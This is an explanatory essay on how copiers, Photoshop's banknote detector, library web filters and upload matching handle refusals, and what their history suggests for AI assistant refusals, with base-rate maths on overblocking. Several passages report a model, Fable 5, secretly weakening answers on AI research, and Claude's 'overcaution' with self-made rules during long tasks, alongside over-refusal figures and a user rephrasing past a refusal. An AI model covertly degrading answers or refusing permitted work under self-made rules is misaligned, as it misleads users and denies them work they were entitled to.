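# What copiers, web filters, upload filters and autocomplete teach about AI refusals

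## What a content-aware tool does, and what counts as acceptance

A content-aware tool is a product that examines what the user is copying, writing, uploading or making, and acts on what it finds. The colour photocopier is an early example. Murdoch, in *Software detection of banknote images*, describes a pattern of small circles that many countries print on their banknotes. A colour copier that detects the circles stops, and the person who put the note on the glass gets no copy. Home computers and printers came next. According to *CDS* (2008), a confidential draft of questions and answers about US banknotes, when someone tries to copy a new $20 note the process "will stop" and the software refers the user to a website about reproducing money. (The draft bears a 2008 date but treats the end of 2003 as still to come, so the text is probably older.)

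AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that respond to ordinary language, also decline some requests. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's assistant Copilot to summarise a magazine article and a think tank's report on the use of AI in the Gaza war. Both were free to read. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request before publication. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the material without a warning.

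Copiers have refused to copy banknotes since the 1990s. Libraries later installed web filters, YouTube began matching uploads against copyrighted works, and search engines began withholding some suggestions. In 2026, two US states passed laws meant to make 3D printers refuse to print gun parts. The makers of AI assistants can therefore draw on some thirty years of experience, but there is reason to doubt how much of it applies to them. A copier only has to detect banknotes, which central banks altered so that machines could find them, whereas an assistant like Copilot has to handle requests about anything.

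### Detection

Every content-aware tool first detects something and then responds to it. Detection works by a planted mark, by fingerprint matching or by a classifier.

Content is easiest for a tool to detect when it carries a mark put there for that purpose. *Software Detection of Currency*, a page of early test results, reports that on one copier the circles printed on banknotes were both necessary and sufficient to prevent a copy. That copier recognises money only by its circles. This method depends on somebody controlling the originals, as central banks control banknotes. Nobody controls the questions that people type into a chat window, so they can't be marked in the same way.

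Fingerprint matching compares an item with a database of known items, without judging its meaning or purpose. *Do You See What I See?* (2022) summarizes it as the question "Have I seen this image, audio, or video before?" The operator turns each known item into a short code, called a hash, and checks the hash of every new upload against the list. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel of a photograph changes shade, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash can still match after small edits, but it sometimes matches an innocent picture too. According to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), platforms that search for known images of child sexual abuse tune perceptual matching very strictly, because they handle so many files and want few of them to need human review. Even strict matching misses anything new, and it cannot tell a pirated film clip from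 the same clip in a review.

A classifier is a program that sorts items it has never seen into categories, such as harmful and harmless. *Outside Looking In* (2022), which deals with moderation in encrypted services, calls such programs "predictive models" to distinguish them from matching. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the AI company maintains a classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Staff write rules about which biology requests to stop and which to allow, develop training data from the rules, and train a smaller AI system on the data. This is hard because helpful and harmful work can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic at first set the classifier to stop almost all biology requests, knowing that it would catch many harmless ones. In August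 the company rewrote the rules, and the classifier then stopped about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests.

An AI assistant's refusals can come from the model itself or from a separate filter. Developers train the model on example answers and on rankings of competing answers, and some also write rules about what it should decline. Filters, often classifiers like Anthropic's, can check a request and stop the main model from answering it.

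### Response

A tool's maker can choose what it does after it flags an item. The tool can block the item, or warn the user and carry on. It can record the event, or report it to someone else, such as a reviewer, a rights holder or the police. It can redirect the user to a substitute, or leave something out without telling the user, which is silent suppression. Many products combine these responses. The banknote system in the *CDS* draft blocks the copy and redirects the user to a website, but the central banks promised that it would not track what individuals do on their computers. Some tools also offer an override, which lets the user or someone the user can ask lift a block, or an appeal, a procedure for contesting the block afterwards.

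From here on, "refusal" means an open refusal, where the user can see that the tool declined the request. Fable 5 launched with both open and hidden restrictions. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. The computational biologist Rob Patro recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026) that on his first try he asked Fable to help rewrite his gene-analysis program in another programming language, and the system immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when users asked for help building cutting-edge AI models, Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Patro could complain because he knew what had happened,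 whereas a researcher who unknowingly got a weakened answer would more likely have concluded that the model was not very good at the task.

Engineers had thought of quiet degradation long before. Herley, Vora and Yang did most of the work for *Detection and Deterrence of Counterfeiting of Valuable Documents* at Hewlett-Packard. They first consider a printer that scores each page and declines to print any page above a threshold, which they found close to unworkable. Such a printer would let a counterfeiter print a banknote that scored too low and stop a legitimate user from printing an ordinary page that scored too high. A test accurate enough to avoid both errors would have to run on every page, and even one extra second per page would slow the printer badly.

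So Herley and his colleagues proposed a crude test with a mild response. The printer counts the pixels in "banknote green". Once a page has used a fifth of the green in a $20 note, the printer starts to vary the shade, and visible bands appear across a forged note. Many innocent pages would also cross the threshold, but in a photograph of trees the green is scattered and the change hardly shows. With any content-aware tool, the less a response affects innocent users, the more detection errors the maker can tolerate. Herley and his colleagues limited the effect partly by making the response hard to notice, and Fable's hidden limits suggest how users may feel about that when they find out.

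With text, even an open refusal can be hard to recognise. A copier either prints or doesn't, but an assistant can also comply partially, by answering only the safe part of a request or by answering in general terms. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) therefore sorts replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question. An AI model did the sorting, and a second model agreed with it in 95.2% of the cases that both judged. The categories are therefore workable, though anyone counting refusals still has to decide which replies count.

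### Errors, and why rare targets make them worse

Overblocking means stopping content or requests that are lawful and harmless. Underblocking means letting through what the tool was meant to stop. In *Konica Bizhub C451 cannot copy checks*, a post on a forum for copier technicians, blazebusiness describes a customer who wanted copies of cheques he had received. The machine displayed a message worded as a warning, that reproduction "may be prohibited", but it blocked the copy by producing a black page. In an AI assistant, overblocking is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which uses violent wording to ask a routine question about stopping a computer program.

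How much a detector overblocks depends heavily on how rare its target is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send a tool 100 million jobs and 1 in 100,000 is illicit, which makes 1,000 illicit jobs and 99,999,000 harmless ones. If the detector catches 99% of the illicit jobs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate), it flags 990 illicit jobs, misses 10, and flags 99,999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged jobs that are illicit, is 990 out of 100,989, or about 1%.

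In general, if *p* is the share of jobs that are illicit, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). With *p* and *s* as before, a lower *f* changes the picture like this:

| False positive rate | Illicit jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 99,999 | about 1% |
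| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | about 1,000 | about 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 990 | about 10 | about 99% |
| 1 in a billion | 990 | about 0.1 | about 99.99% |

With a false-positive rate of one in a billion, the tool flags one harmless job in every ten batches of this size. Its maker can block flagged jobs outright and offer no appeal, and almost no innocent user will ever notice. Catching every illicit job instead of 99% of them would add ten correct flags.

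The effect is well known in other fields. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses the same proportions for a search for extraterrestrial signals, where 10 in a million are real and the detector errs 0.1% of the time. A careless astronomer would be 99.9% sure of a detection that has a 1% chance of being real. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detection systems need a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate must be.

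*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) examines what happens when a system requires more matching attributes before it flags someone. False positives fall very fast, but beyond a certain point the system also starts to miss its real targets. To cut the false positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion without missing them, a maker needs a better signal as well as a stricter detector, and a planted mark is about as good a signal as there is.

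Precision also depends on how often people use the tool for illicit jobs. If 1 job in 100 were illicit, the detector with the 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 91%. An error rate measured on one product is therefore a poor guide to what share of flags will be right on another.

Precision also doesn't describe what an ordinary user experiences. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless jobs to the 0.1% detector gets one wrongful flag on average, which is probably bearable if the tool only shows a warning. If the tool reports people to the police, about 100,000 harmless jobs lead to a report, and the 1% precision becomes the figure that matters. Companies often publish neither the false positive rate nor the precision. For instance, Anthropic's statement that Fable's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions counts correct and mistaken flags together, so readers can't work out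 either figure from it.

### Signs of acceptance, and their weaknesses

Acceptance is hard to observe directly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier work in which users consistently preferred full compliance to any style of refusal, but a person can prefer an answer and still think it reasonable for the tool to decline. For most of the older tools, the evidence is indirect: complaints, workarounds, people leaving the product, lawsuits, legislation, and whether the feature survives.

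Complaints are the easiest evidence to find and probably the easiest to misread. They reflect how loud the affected people are more than how many of them there are. Anthropic estimated that Fable's hidden limits would touch about 0.03% of traffic, yet the protest was fierce because the people affected were AI researchers and developers with large audiences. Users who complain can also be wrong about the cause. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) covers a second wave of complaints in November 2026, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesman denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He also confirmed that the company had limited some of the newest model's AI research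 skills during training. Users can hardly tell a deliberate limit from a self-made rule or a plain mistake.

Workarounds are better evidence of a real obstacle because they take effort. One user in El Touny's small survey got an answer from ChatGPT about the US government's AI plan only after rephrasing the question. El Touny argues that people use such tricks out of necessity, not defiance. That is plausible for this user but much less so for a counterfeiter. Both look for workarounds, so a count of workarounds includes both. A successful workaround may also end the complaints.

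People can leave a product only if they have an alternative. The engineer Pietro Schirano, one of the complainers in Pearl's article, built an add-on that redirects work meant for Claude to one of two other AI models, Astra or Neon. Buyers of inkjet printers had no such choice if the *CDS* draft is right that all the major manufacturers were working with the central banks. Even when people have a choice, those who stay may be putting up with the restriction because they value everything else the product does.

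Lawsuits are weak evidence of what users accept, because a ruling settles only what is lawful. Suing also takes money, a lawyer and a harm that a court recognises, so an annoyance that wastes a minute for each of a million people may never reach a judge. A single determined plaintiff can still sue over a feature that hardly anyone else minds. Legislation has a similar weakness, since it reflects what legislators and organised groups want, and many of them may never use the tool.

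A feature can last twenty years without being accepted if a law requires it, if removing it would cost the maker more than keeping it, or if few people know about it. The last of these is a serious possibility for banknote detection. Central Banking's *Central Banks close the net on counterfeiters* reports that from 2000 the central banks of the G10 countries persuaded manufacturers to include "secret" anti-counterfeiting systems in their scanners and printers. The *CDS* draft withholds the names of the companies that took part and any comment on what stops colour copiers from copying US notes. People cannot object to a restriction they do not know about, so their silence is not evidence that they accept it.

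Fable's hidden limits became known within a few hours. Goldman traces the protest to one paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes its safety tests. Without that paragraph, researchers would have had only the weakened answers as evidence. The day after the release, the company promised to make the limits visible.

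## Copiers and image editors that reject banknotes, from the 1990s to today

Anyone who accepts a forged banknote usually bears the loss, because the authorities confiscate it without compensation. Counterfeiting took artistic skill and costly equipment until the 1980s, when better copiers and cheap graphics software made it possible for ordinary people, according to *Background and Motivation for the Study*, a chapter of a National Academies report on the design of US banknotes.

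In the early 1990s the G10 central banks set up a group to study the threat from colour copiers and scanners. As Mitchell recounts in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, it grew into the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which is responsible for the software that still stops people from opening banknote images in Photoshop.

### A label for copiers

A copier can recognise banknotes by checking each page for the stored features of particular notes. One early device did this on copiers that scan the original four times. It used the first three scans to look for a note's watermark, edges and red seal, and if they were all in the right place, it blacked out the page on the fourth. Storing these features took so much memory that the device could hold only a few kinds of note. A copier already in use couldn't recognise a new note until somebody added that note's features.

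*Image processing device and method for identifying an input image* (Katoh, Ohmae and colleagues, 1998), a patent owned by the Japanese electronics company Omron, proposes putting the same small pattern on every document that people may not copy. The copier then only has to find the pattern. In one version, it looks for identical small marks, records their positions, and counts how many lie along the outline of a set shape. If enough of them do, it stops the copy. The method also works for future notes, as long as the issuer prints the pattern on them. An ordinary document is very unlikely to contain the pattern by chance, so the copier should hardly ever block one by mistake. The inventors also wanted the marks to be hard to notice, so that people wouldn't tamper with them.

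Central banks put a pattern of this kind on their notes without announcing it. Markus Kuhn, a security researcher at Cambridge, found it in early 2002. According to *EURion constellation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, he noticed the pattern on the 10-euro note while experimenting with a Xerox copier that refused banknotes. He named it after the constellation Orion and the currency code EUR. Kuhn (2002), in *The EURion Constellation*, describes five circles, each about a millimetre across and usually yellow, though often green or orange. A simple filter can pick them out in the blue channel, one of the three colour layers of a digital image, and the machine then checks whether they form the right arrangement.

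Kuhn's discovery didn't settle who invented the circles. Omron is usually named as the inventor, but a mailing-list post, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, calls this hearsay. The post also reports that one copier reacted even to a sheet that was blank except for five circles.

### A closed detector for home computers

Copiers with this detector could not stop people from scanning a note at home and printing it on an inkjet. According to the Federal Reserve and US Treasury's *Counterfeit Deterrence*, the digitally made share of counterfeit notes detected in the United States rose from less than 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% in 2002. The Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, seized computers and other digital equipment 555 times in 2002. Counterfeits were still rare, at an estimated one or two in every 10,000 US notes worldwide, so the worry was mainly about the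 trend.

The G10 governors had already authorised a system against computer-based counterfeiting in May 2000, according to *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004), published by the Bank for International Settlements, where the central banks' group meets. This became the Counterfeit Deterrence System, a detector that manufacturers could build into printers, scanners and image editors. The confidential *CDS* draft gives three reasons for choosing this technology: issuers could easily add it to their notes, it would work on many countries' notes, and the computer industry could deploy it widely.

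Digimarc, an American digital watermarking company, built the detector. A digital watermark is a pattern hidden in an image that software can find but people generally can't see. Mitchell describes Digimarc's watermark as central to the system. So the central banks were repeating their approach to copiers, with a mark that is harder to find.

Manufacturers got the code for free but had to keep quiet about it. In Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, a Federal Reserve spokeswoman cited confidentiality agreements when she declined to say how many companies used it. Foster (2004), a Federal Reserve official, wrote in a draft statement of 6 January 2004 that printer suppliers had agreed not to release details. Outsiders could still find traces of the code. In *HP printers and currency anti-copying measures*, Smith (2004) reported finding the address of rulesforuse.org,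 the central banks' website on copying money, in the driver software of his Hewlett-Packard photo printer. He concluded that the company had shipped currency detection since at least the summer of 2002.

The companies that installed the detector knew little more about how it worked than their customers did. In a talk in May 2004, Steven Murdoch of Cambridge, who wrote *Software Detection of Currency*, listed Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that contained it. He noted that even the developers of such programs didn't know the algorithm. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had agreed to refuse certain files without being able to see how the detector identified them.

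### What Murdoch found out

Murdoch tried to work out the rule by automatically generating altered images of banknotes, running them through the software and recording which ones it rejected.

Murdoch first tested the assumption that the software looked for Kuhn's circles, as copiers do. One image of a £10 note contained every known instance of the circles, and the software opened it normally. It rejected a slightly different image of the same note, even after Murdoch had blanked out the circles. A picture of part of a $20 note that contained no circles also triggered the warning. The circles were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger it, and *Software Detection of Currency* concludes that they probably play no part in the software. In August 2004, *EU prepares ban on banknote forgery software*, a report by the digital rights group EDRi on plans for a European law, still said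 that the software looked for five tiny circles.

He then looked for the smallest pieces of a £20 note that the software would still reject. He found them in several parts of the note, and the smallest were about a tenth as wide as the whole scan. Whatever the detector responds to must therefore be spread over much of the note, as a watermark would be. A simple count of colours couldn't explain the results, because the software accepted one image and rejected another with identical counts.

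Murdoch also noticed that the software quickly showed its warning for unaltered banknotes and quickly opened ordinary pictures, but took several extra seconds on borderline images. He suggested that it runs a series of tests, from quick ones to slower and presumably more accurate ones, and adds up a score. It would reject an image once the score was high enough, open it once the score was low enough, and go on to the next test only if the score was in between. If he was right, most files never reach the slow tests, which avoids the delay that had worried Herley and his colleagues.

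Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro accepted and rejected the same borderline images, which suggested that both contained the same code. Murdoch found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock symbol, in that code.

Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive, and he thought the designers had chosen to miss some banknotes to avoid blocking innocent pictures. Adobe's statement that it had rejected earlier versions because they wrongly flagged too many images supports his view. But this evidence can't be used to calculate a false positive rate, because Murdoch mostly altered banknotes, and false positives would be more likely to turn up among the millions of ordinary pictures that customers open. When he summarised his work on a poster in 2006, how the system worked was still not public.

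### The outcry over Photoshop CS

Adobe released Photoshop CS in the autumn of 2003 without telling customers about the detector. In January 2004 a customer asked on Adobe's online forum why the $649 program behaved so strangely with a picture of a $20 bill. Rapoza (2004), in *Software Users Shouldnt be Treated Like Criminals*, reports that when his colleagues at the magazine eWeek tried to open such a picture, Photoshop didn't open it and showed a window with the message "This application does not support the unauthorized processing of banknote images" and a link to rulesforuse.org.

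Emails that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has since published show how Adobe prepared its answer. In the first, sent on the evening of 7 January, Kevin Connor of Adobe told Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada that the online outcry had finally begun and that it had "taken a little longer than I expected". The central banks had given Adobe a communication kit, but Connor found it suited to journalists and telephone calls and no use for a forum. He therefore drafted his own reply to customers and asked Wall to tell him as soon as possible whether it was acceptable. Foster (2004), in *Cat's out of the bag*, forwarded Connor's email to colleagues in several US agencies. She told them on the morning of 8 January that the draft was fine with a few minor edits and that events were unfolding much as the group had anticipated.

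Adobe posted the reply that evening. A user called Nagash (2004) copied it to a photographers' forum in *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?*, so it can be compared with Connor's draft. Both versions concede that the software will stop customers from scanning their own banknotes even for a legal purpose. Both say that central banks are responsible for supplying usable images, and that customers who find the supply inadequate "should let them know". Connor's draft said the company wanted to "largely satisfy government requests" without affecting normal use. The published reply omits that phrase and adds an argument that digital counterfeiting was growing exponentially, along with a promise that the detector was not a step towards Adobe becoming "Big Brother". The emails don't show who asked for which change.

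Many of the complaints were about secrecy. Route Fifty reports that the central banks' group had asked Adobe not to publicise the detector. Connor also told the Associated Press that the average consumer would never run into it, so it "just didn't seem like something meaningful to communicate" (CRN, *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures*). Pallatto (2004), in *Adobe Anti-Counterfeiting*, found this silence more disturbing than the block. He argued that customers were bound to take the refusal for a bug, and that telling them a detector existed would not have told counterfeiters how to beat it. This seems right, particularly as the program displayed a link to the central banks' website every time it refused. In the same Associated Press story, the security expert Gene Spafford asked what else the code might be doing, since it wasn't Adobe's. Adobe could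 not easily answer, because it had no access to the source code. In March the central banks made public their assurance about tracking. Colour printers that put identifying dots on every page came to public attention soon afterwards, but they use a different technology.

Other users objected because the block interfered with legitimate work. Jason Sheldon, a designer quoted in The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004), had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes, but Photoshop still blocked them. Adobe's support staff first told him that he shouldn't be scanning banknotes, then that he should ask the Bank of England for special notes that Photoshop would accept, which the Bank had never heard of. Sheldon could not use his permission to override the block, and neither Adobe nor the Bank could lift it for him. Rapoza wrote that he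 would not have objected to a program that only displayed a warning.

People also asked what Adobe would block next, and most often guessed copyrighted or sexually explicit images. Rapoza imagined the program mistaking a parent's photo of a naked toddler at Christmas for child pornography. On the photographers' forum, Dave Baker asked how people would feel if a word processor refused to write a ransom demand, and then how they would feel if they were scriptwriters. In 2004 he was joking about an absurd future, but an AI assistant can receive that request today. Adobe replied that counterfeiting was a special case and that the central banks "would have no reason to want to restrict anything other than bank notes".

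Not everybody was angry. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the technology. Ed Peters, on the same forum as Baker, said he wouldn't be overly concerned until it interfered with something he was trying to do, and another user recommended going back to Photoshop 7. But Connor, the manager responsible for explaining the block to customers, was worried. In emails that Foster (2004) forwarded on 16 January, a week into the outcry, he warned Wall that the affair might begin to hurt sales and damage the brand. He didn't know how much the software blocked, and asked which pictures of money customers could still open.

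By then users had found ways round it. Wall told Connor that the central banks meant the system to deter casual or inadvertent copying, never to be a "perfect barrier". He said its weaknesses came from compromises that kept it from annoying ordinary users.

### Lawful copies

The Counterfeit Detection Act of 1992 and the Treasury's rules allow anyone to print a colour picture of US currency if it is one-sided and its length and width are both less than three quarters, or both more than one and a half times, those of the real note. Afterwards, the person must destroy or delete everything used to make it, including the digital files.

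Photoshop couldn't apply these rules because they concern the finished copy, and it blocked the picture when the user tried to open it, before anyone had chosen a size or decided whether to print the back. A designer who wants a two-metre-wide poster of a $20 bill has to start from the same scan as a counterfeiter, so a detector that only has information about the original can't distinguish them. A printer at least receives the final size, but it can't determine whether the user will print the other side of the sheet. No tool can determine whether the user will later delete the files.

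The mismatch was smaller in other countries. Wall wrote to Connor that Japanese law essentially prohibits the use of banknote images, so the block stopped few lawful copies there.

Sheldon had wanted British notes, but central banks elsewhere responded by supplying images that the detector would accept. In January 2004 the supply was still uneven. The Bank of Canada was about to introduce a policy for giving out images and was preparing a set for graphic artists. The European Central Bank (ECB) had a restricted website with high-resolution images for registered professionals and was still planning to add unmarked ones. The Swiss National Bank would provide images once the matter became an issue in Switzerland. The United States was further ahead. In September, Foster (2004) listed among the Federal Reserve's key messages that the public could download images of new notes from the Bureau of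 Engraving and Printing, which prints the notes.

### What happened after 2004

Photoshop still prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes, according to Adobe's undated help page *Photoshop and CDS*, which refers them to rulesforuse.org for each country's law and for images they may use. The central banks' group has grown from 27 members in 2004 to 36 and still deploys the technology, according to its website (CBCDG). Digimarc (2022) announced that its contract with the group would run until the end of 2029.

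Photoshop's banknote detector has not been extended to other kinds of images, as some users had feared it would be. Adobe's help page mentions only banknotes, and customers can still open a copyrighted photograph or a nude in Photoshop. (Photoshop's built-in AI image generator does block some prompts, but that is a separate filter.) On copiers the restriction did reach a little further, since the Konica machine printed a black page instead of a customer's cheques. This was not very surprising, because Katoh and his colleagues had proposed their pattern for securities as well as banknotes from the start.

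Adobe's critics had better reason to worry that companies would be forced to include the detector. The ECB's *Euro banknotes* (August 2004) describes a public consultation on an EU-wide law that would have required this of all manufacturers and importers of computer hardware and software. EDRi, citing the British newspaper The Observer, expected a draft before the end of the year. It also relayed an objection from the journalist Declan McCullagh, who pointed out that such a law works only if users can't modify their software and if its supplier is within reach of European law. Neither condition generally holds for open-source programs, whose code anyone may change.

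The EU does not seem to have passed any such law. A year later, the ECB's *The euro banknotes* (2005) listed security features, public education and police work as the main defences against counterfeits and didn't mention the proposal. That omission doesn't show whether McCullagh's objection, industry opposition or a loss of interest ended the plan. Adobe's help page still says the company included the detector at the central banks' request. Legislators returned to the idea of compulsory detection in 2026, this time to stop 3D printers from making gun parts.

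The available figures don't show whether the block reduced counterfeiting, but they aren't encouraging. The National Academies put the digitally made share of counterfeits detected within the United States at 54% in 2005. According to Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014), inkjet and laser printers later accounted for nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeits recovered there in a year. The later figure is a share of value, so the two aren't strictly comparable. One woman pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake bills on a Hewlett-Packard printer.

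On the other hand, the value of counterfeits that Americans passed to one another stayed roughly constant, at $40 to $50 million a year, while home printers became better and far more common. The block may have kept that value from rising, but redesigned notes and police work could equally explain why it didn't rise, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the detector. The block may have worked well against teenagers and bored office workers, the casual copiers Wall had in mind, but done very little to stop anyone determined.

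### Why the block lasted

It is therefore hard to explain the block's survival by its success against forgers. Secrecy can't explain it after January 2004, when anyone who searched for the error message could find out what it was. Opposition probably stayed small because so few people ever see the message. Most Photoshop users edit photographs and logos for years without opening a picture of a banknote. In the forum thread that began with complaints about censorship, one user reported scanning a $10 and a $100 note for fun and opening both normally, and another pointed out that only certain notes triggered the message.

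The detector rarely rejects other images by mistake, because it looks for a mark added to banknotes for this purpose and can require a very close match. A program that judged whether a picture looked like money would have trouble with play money, share certificates and ornate wedding invitations. The central banks also accepted that some banknotes would get through, so they could require an even closer match. Adobe, which would have had to deal with the complaints, could refuse versions that made too many mistakes.

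These advantages help the detector recognize banknotes, which it does very well, but they don't help it identify counterfeiters. Nobody has counted, but designers may well outnumber forgers among people who open pictures of money in a $649 design program. If so, most refusals affect people with a lawful purpose, even though every picture the detector flagged did show a banknote. In terms of the base-rate calculation, its precision could be near 100% for detecting banknotes but quite low for detecting crime.

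The block was tolerable only because the official images gave designers with lawful work another way to finish the job, without anyone having to judge their intentions. This is possible only because the target is unusually narrow. A single bureau prints all US banknotes, so it can also supply a usable picture of each one. The arrangement still failed some people, as Sheldon discovered, and they had no way to appeal.

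Other explanations are less flattering. The code cost Adobe nothing, and removing it would have meant a public quarrel with several dozen central banks. Customers had few alternatives, since Paint Shop Pro and the image editor from the Taiwanese company Ulead also blocked banknotes. Sheldon could have returned to Photoshop 7, but he didn't want to lose the new features. The quiet since 2004 could equally mean that the public finds the block reasonable or that a small group of designers gave up complaining, found a way round it, or bought a stock photograph.

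## Web filters in schools and libraries, 1996 to 2012

The companies that began selling web filters in the 1990s had to rely on the words on a page or on lists of sites they compiled themselves, because web pages carry no built-in mark like the one on banknotes.

### Word lists and site lists

The simplest filters search text for forbidden strings of letters. In April 1996 the internet provider AOL stopped people in Scunthorpe, England, from opening accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. AOL's first fix was to have them register as residents of "Sconthorpe". Programmers still call this kind of mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

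Web filters also blocked pages because an innocent word contained a forbidden one. The Free Expression Policy Project's *Internet Filters* (2006) gives hundreds of examples of wrongly blocked material, including websites that mentioned Middlesex County. Matching only whole words prevents this error, but it doesn't help when the whole word is innocent in its context. SurfWatch blocked the University of Kansas's Archie R. Dykes medical library. CYBERsitter blocked an Amnesty International news item that reported "at least 21" people killed or wounded in Indonesia, presumably because pornographic sites tell visitors they must be at least 21. AI assistants make a similar mistake when they balk at "killing" a computer process.

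By 2001 the filters that libraries bought worked mainly from lists of sites. When someone requested a page, the program checked whether its address was listed in a category that the library had switched on, such as "Pornography", and displayed a notice if it was. This lookup was as mechanical as fingerprint matching, but the filter company again needed word searches to decide which of some two billion pages to list.

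*American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002), a federal trial court opinion from Pennsylvania, describes how filtering companies built their block lists. They used search engines and links to collect pages they might block, sorted them with text-analysis software, and had staff review some or all of them. Each company had between eight and a few dozen reviewers, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day, so the reviewers took shortcuts. They often blocked a whole site based on its front page. One product blocked all of the news magazine Salon because of a regular column about sex. Companies seldom rechecked the sites on their lists, even though a different site might later take over a listed address. The software could not interpret images, so it could miss a page of explicit pictures with no text.

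Filter companies treated their lists of blocked sites as trade secrets. A librarian could look up one address at a time but could not read the whole list, and so didn't fully know what the library was blocking. Adobe similarly didn't fully know how the banknote detector in Photoshop worked.

### What a stricter setting cost

Most filters let the buyer choose how strict to be. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues measured the effect of this choice in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2002. They ran 24 searches for health information and 6 for pornography, imitating how teenagers use search engines, and classified the results as 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries, and one for home computers, at two or three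 settings each.

The percentages below are their averages. The last two columns apply those averages to the number of sites in the test.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornography blocked | Health sites lost (of 2,467) | Pornographic sites missed (of 516) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% | about 35 | about 67 |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% | about 123 | about 52 |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% | about 592 | about 46 |

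The most restrictive setting blocked about 21 more pornographic sites and about 557 more health sites than the least restrictive one, or roughly 27 extra health sites for each extra pornographic one. Most of those health sites were blocked at the last step, which added about 470 health sites and perhaps five pornographic ones. Counting only these two kinds of site, precision (the share of blocked sites that were pornographic) fell from about 93% at the least restrictive setting to about 44% at the most restrictive. It would be even lower in a library where few people looked for pornography.

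Even the mildest setting blocked about 10% of the health sites found by searching for terms such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The Advocate (2002) lists a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on sexually transmitted diseases among the blocked sites. Caroline Richardson told the Associated Press (2002) that people without internet access at home were also at the highest risk of some of the medical problems they might want to look up.

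The choice of product mattered much less than the setting. At the least restrictive setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst 2.3%. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation that conducted the study with the Michigan researchers, therefore concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research so long as nobody used the strictest settings. But InternetNews' *Study* reports that many schools, libraries and parents did use them. Administrators probably heard about every obscene picture that appeared on a school's screens, but seldom heard when a pupil gave up trying to open a page on birth control.

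The EFF, which opposed compulsory filtering, found an even wider gap between filter settings when it searched for topics that US states require schools to teach. The least restrictive settings in common use blocked between 0.5% and 5% of the results, and the most restrictive blocked 70% or more. At one high school, the filter blocked 46% of the pages related to pogo sticks.

Better software has not removed the problem. Tutor (2025) writes in *Parents' Survey* that filters still often miss obscene content and can also block too much information about medical treatment and relationships. The report was written for the conservative Heritage Foundation and focuses mainly on the danger of children seeing pornography.

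### The law that made libraries filter

By late 2002, 73% of American schools used filters, according to PBS (2002). In 2000, only 7% of libraries had filters on all their public terminals, a figure cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 made filtering a condition of federal grants and of discounts on internet access. The discounts were worth $58.5 million to libraries in the year to June 2002.

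A library that took the money had to run a filter on every computer with internet access, including staff-only ones. The filter had to block obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images "harmful to minors" when a minor was using the computer. Under the Act's override, a library official "may" disable the filter for "bona fide research or other lawful purposes", although libraries with the discounts could do this only for adults.

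A group of libraries, library users and website publishers sued. Three federal judges heard 20 witnesses over eight days, and much of the evidence concerned error rates. The government's expert, Cory Finnell, examined the sites that filters had blocked in three library systems. In Tacoma, Washington, 53 of 836 blocks were wrong, or about 6%, and in Westerville, Ohio, 27 of 185 were wrong, or about 15%, so the precision was about 94% in Tacoma and 85% in Westerville. These error rates can't be compared with Richardson's percentages, because hers are shares of all the health sites in her test and Finnell's are shares of the blocked sites only.

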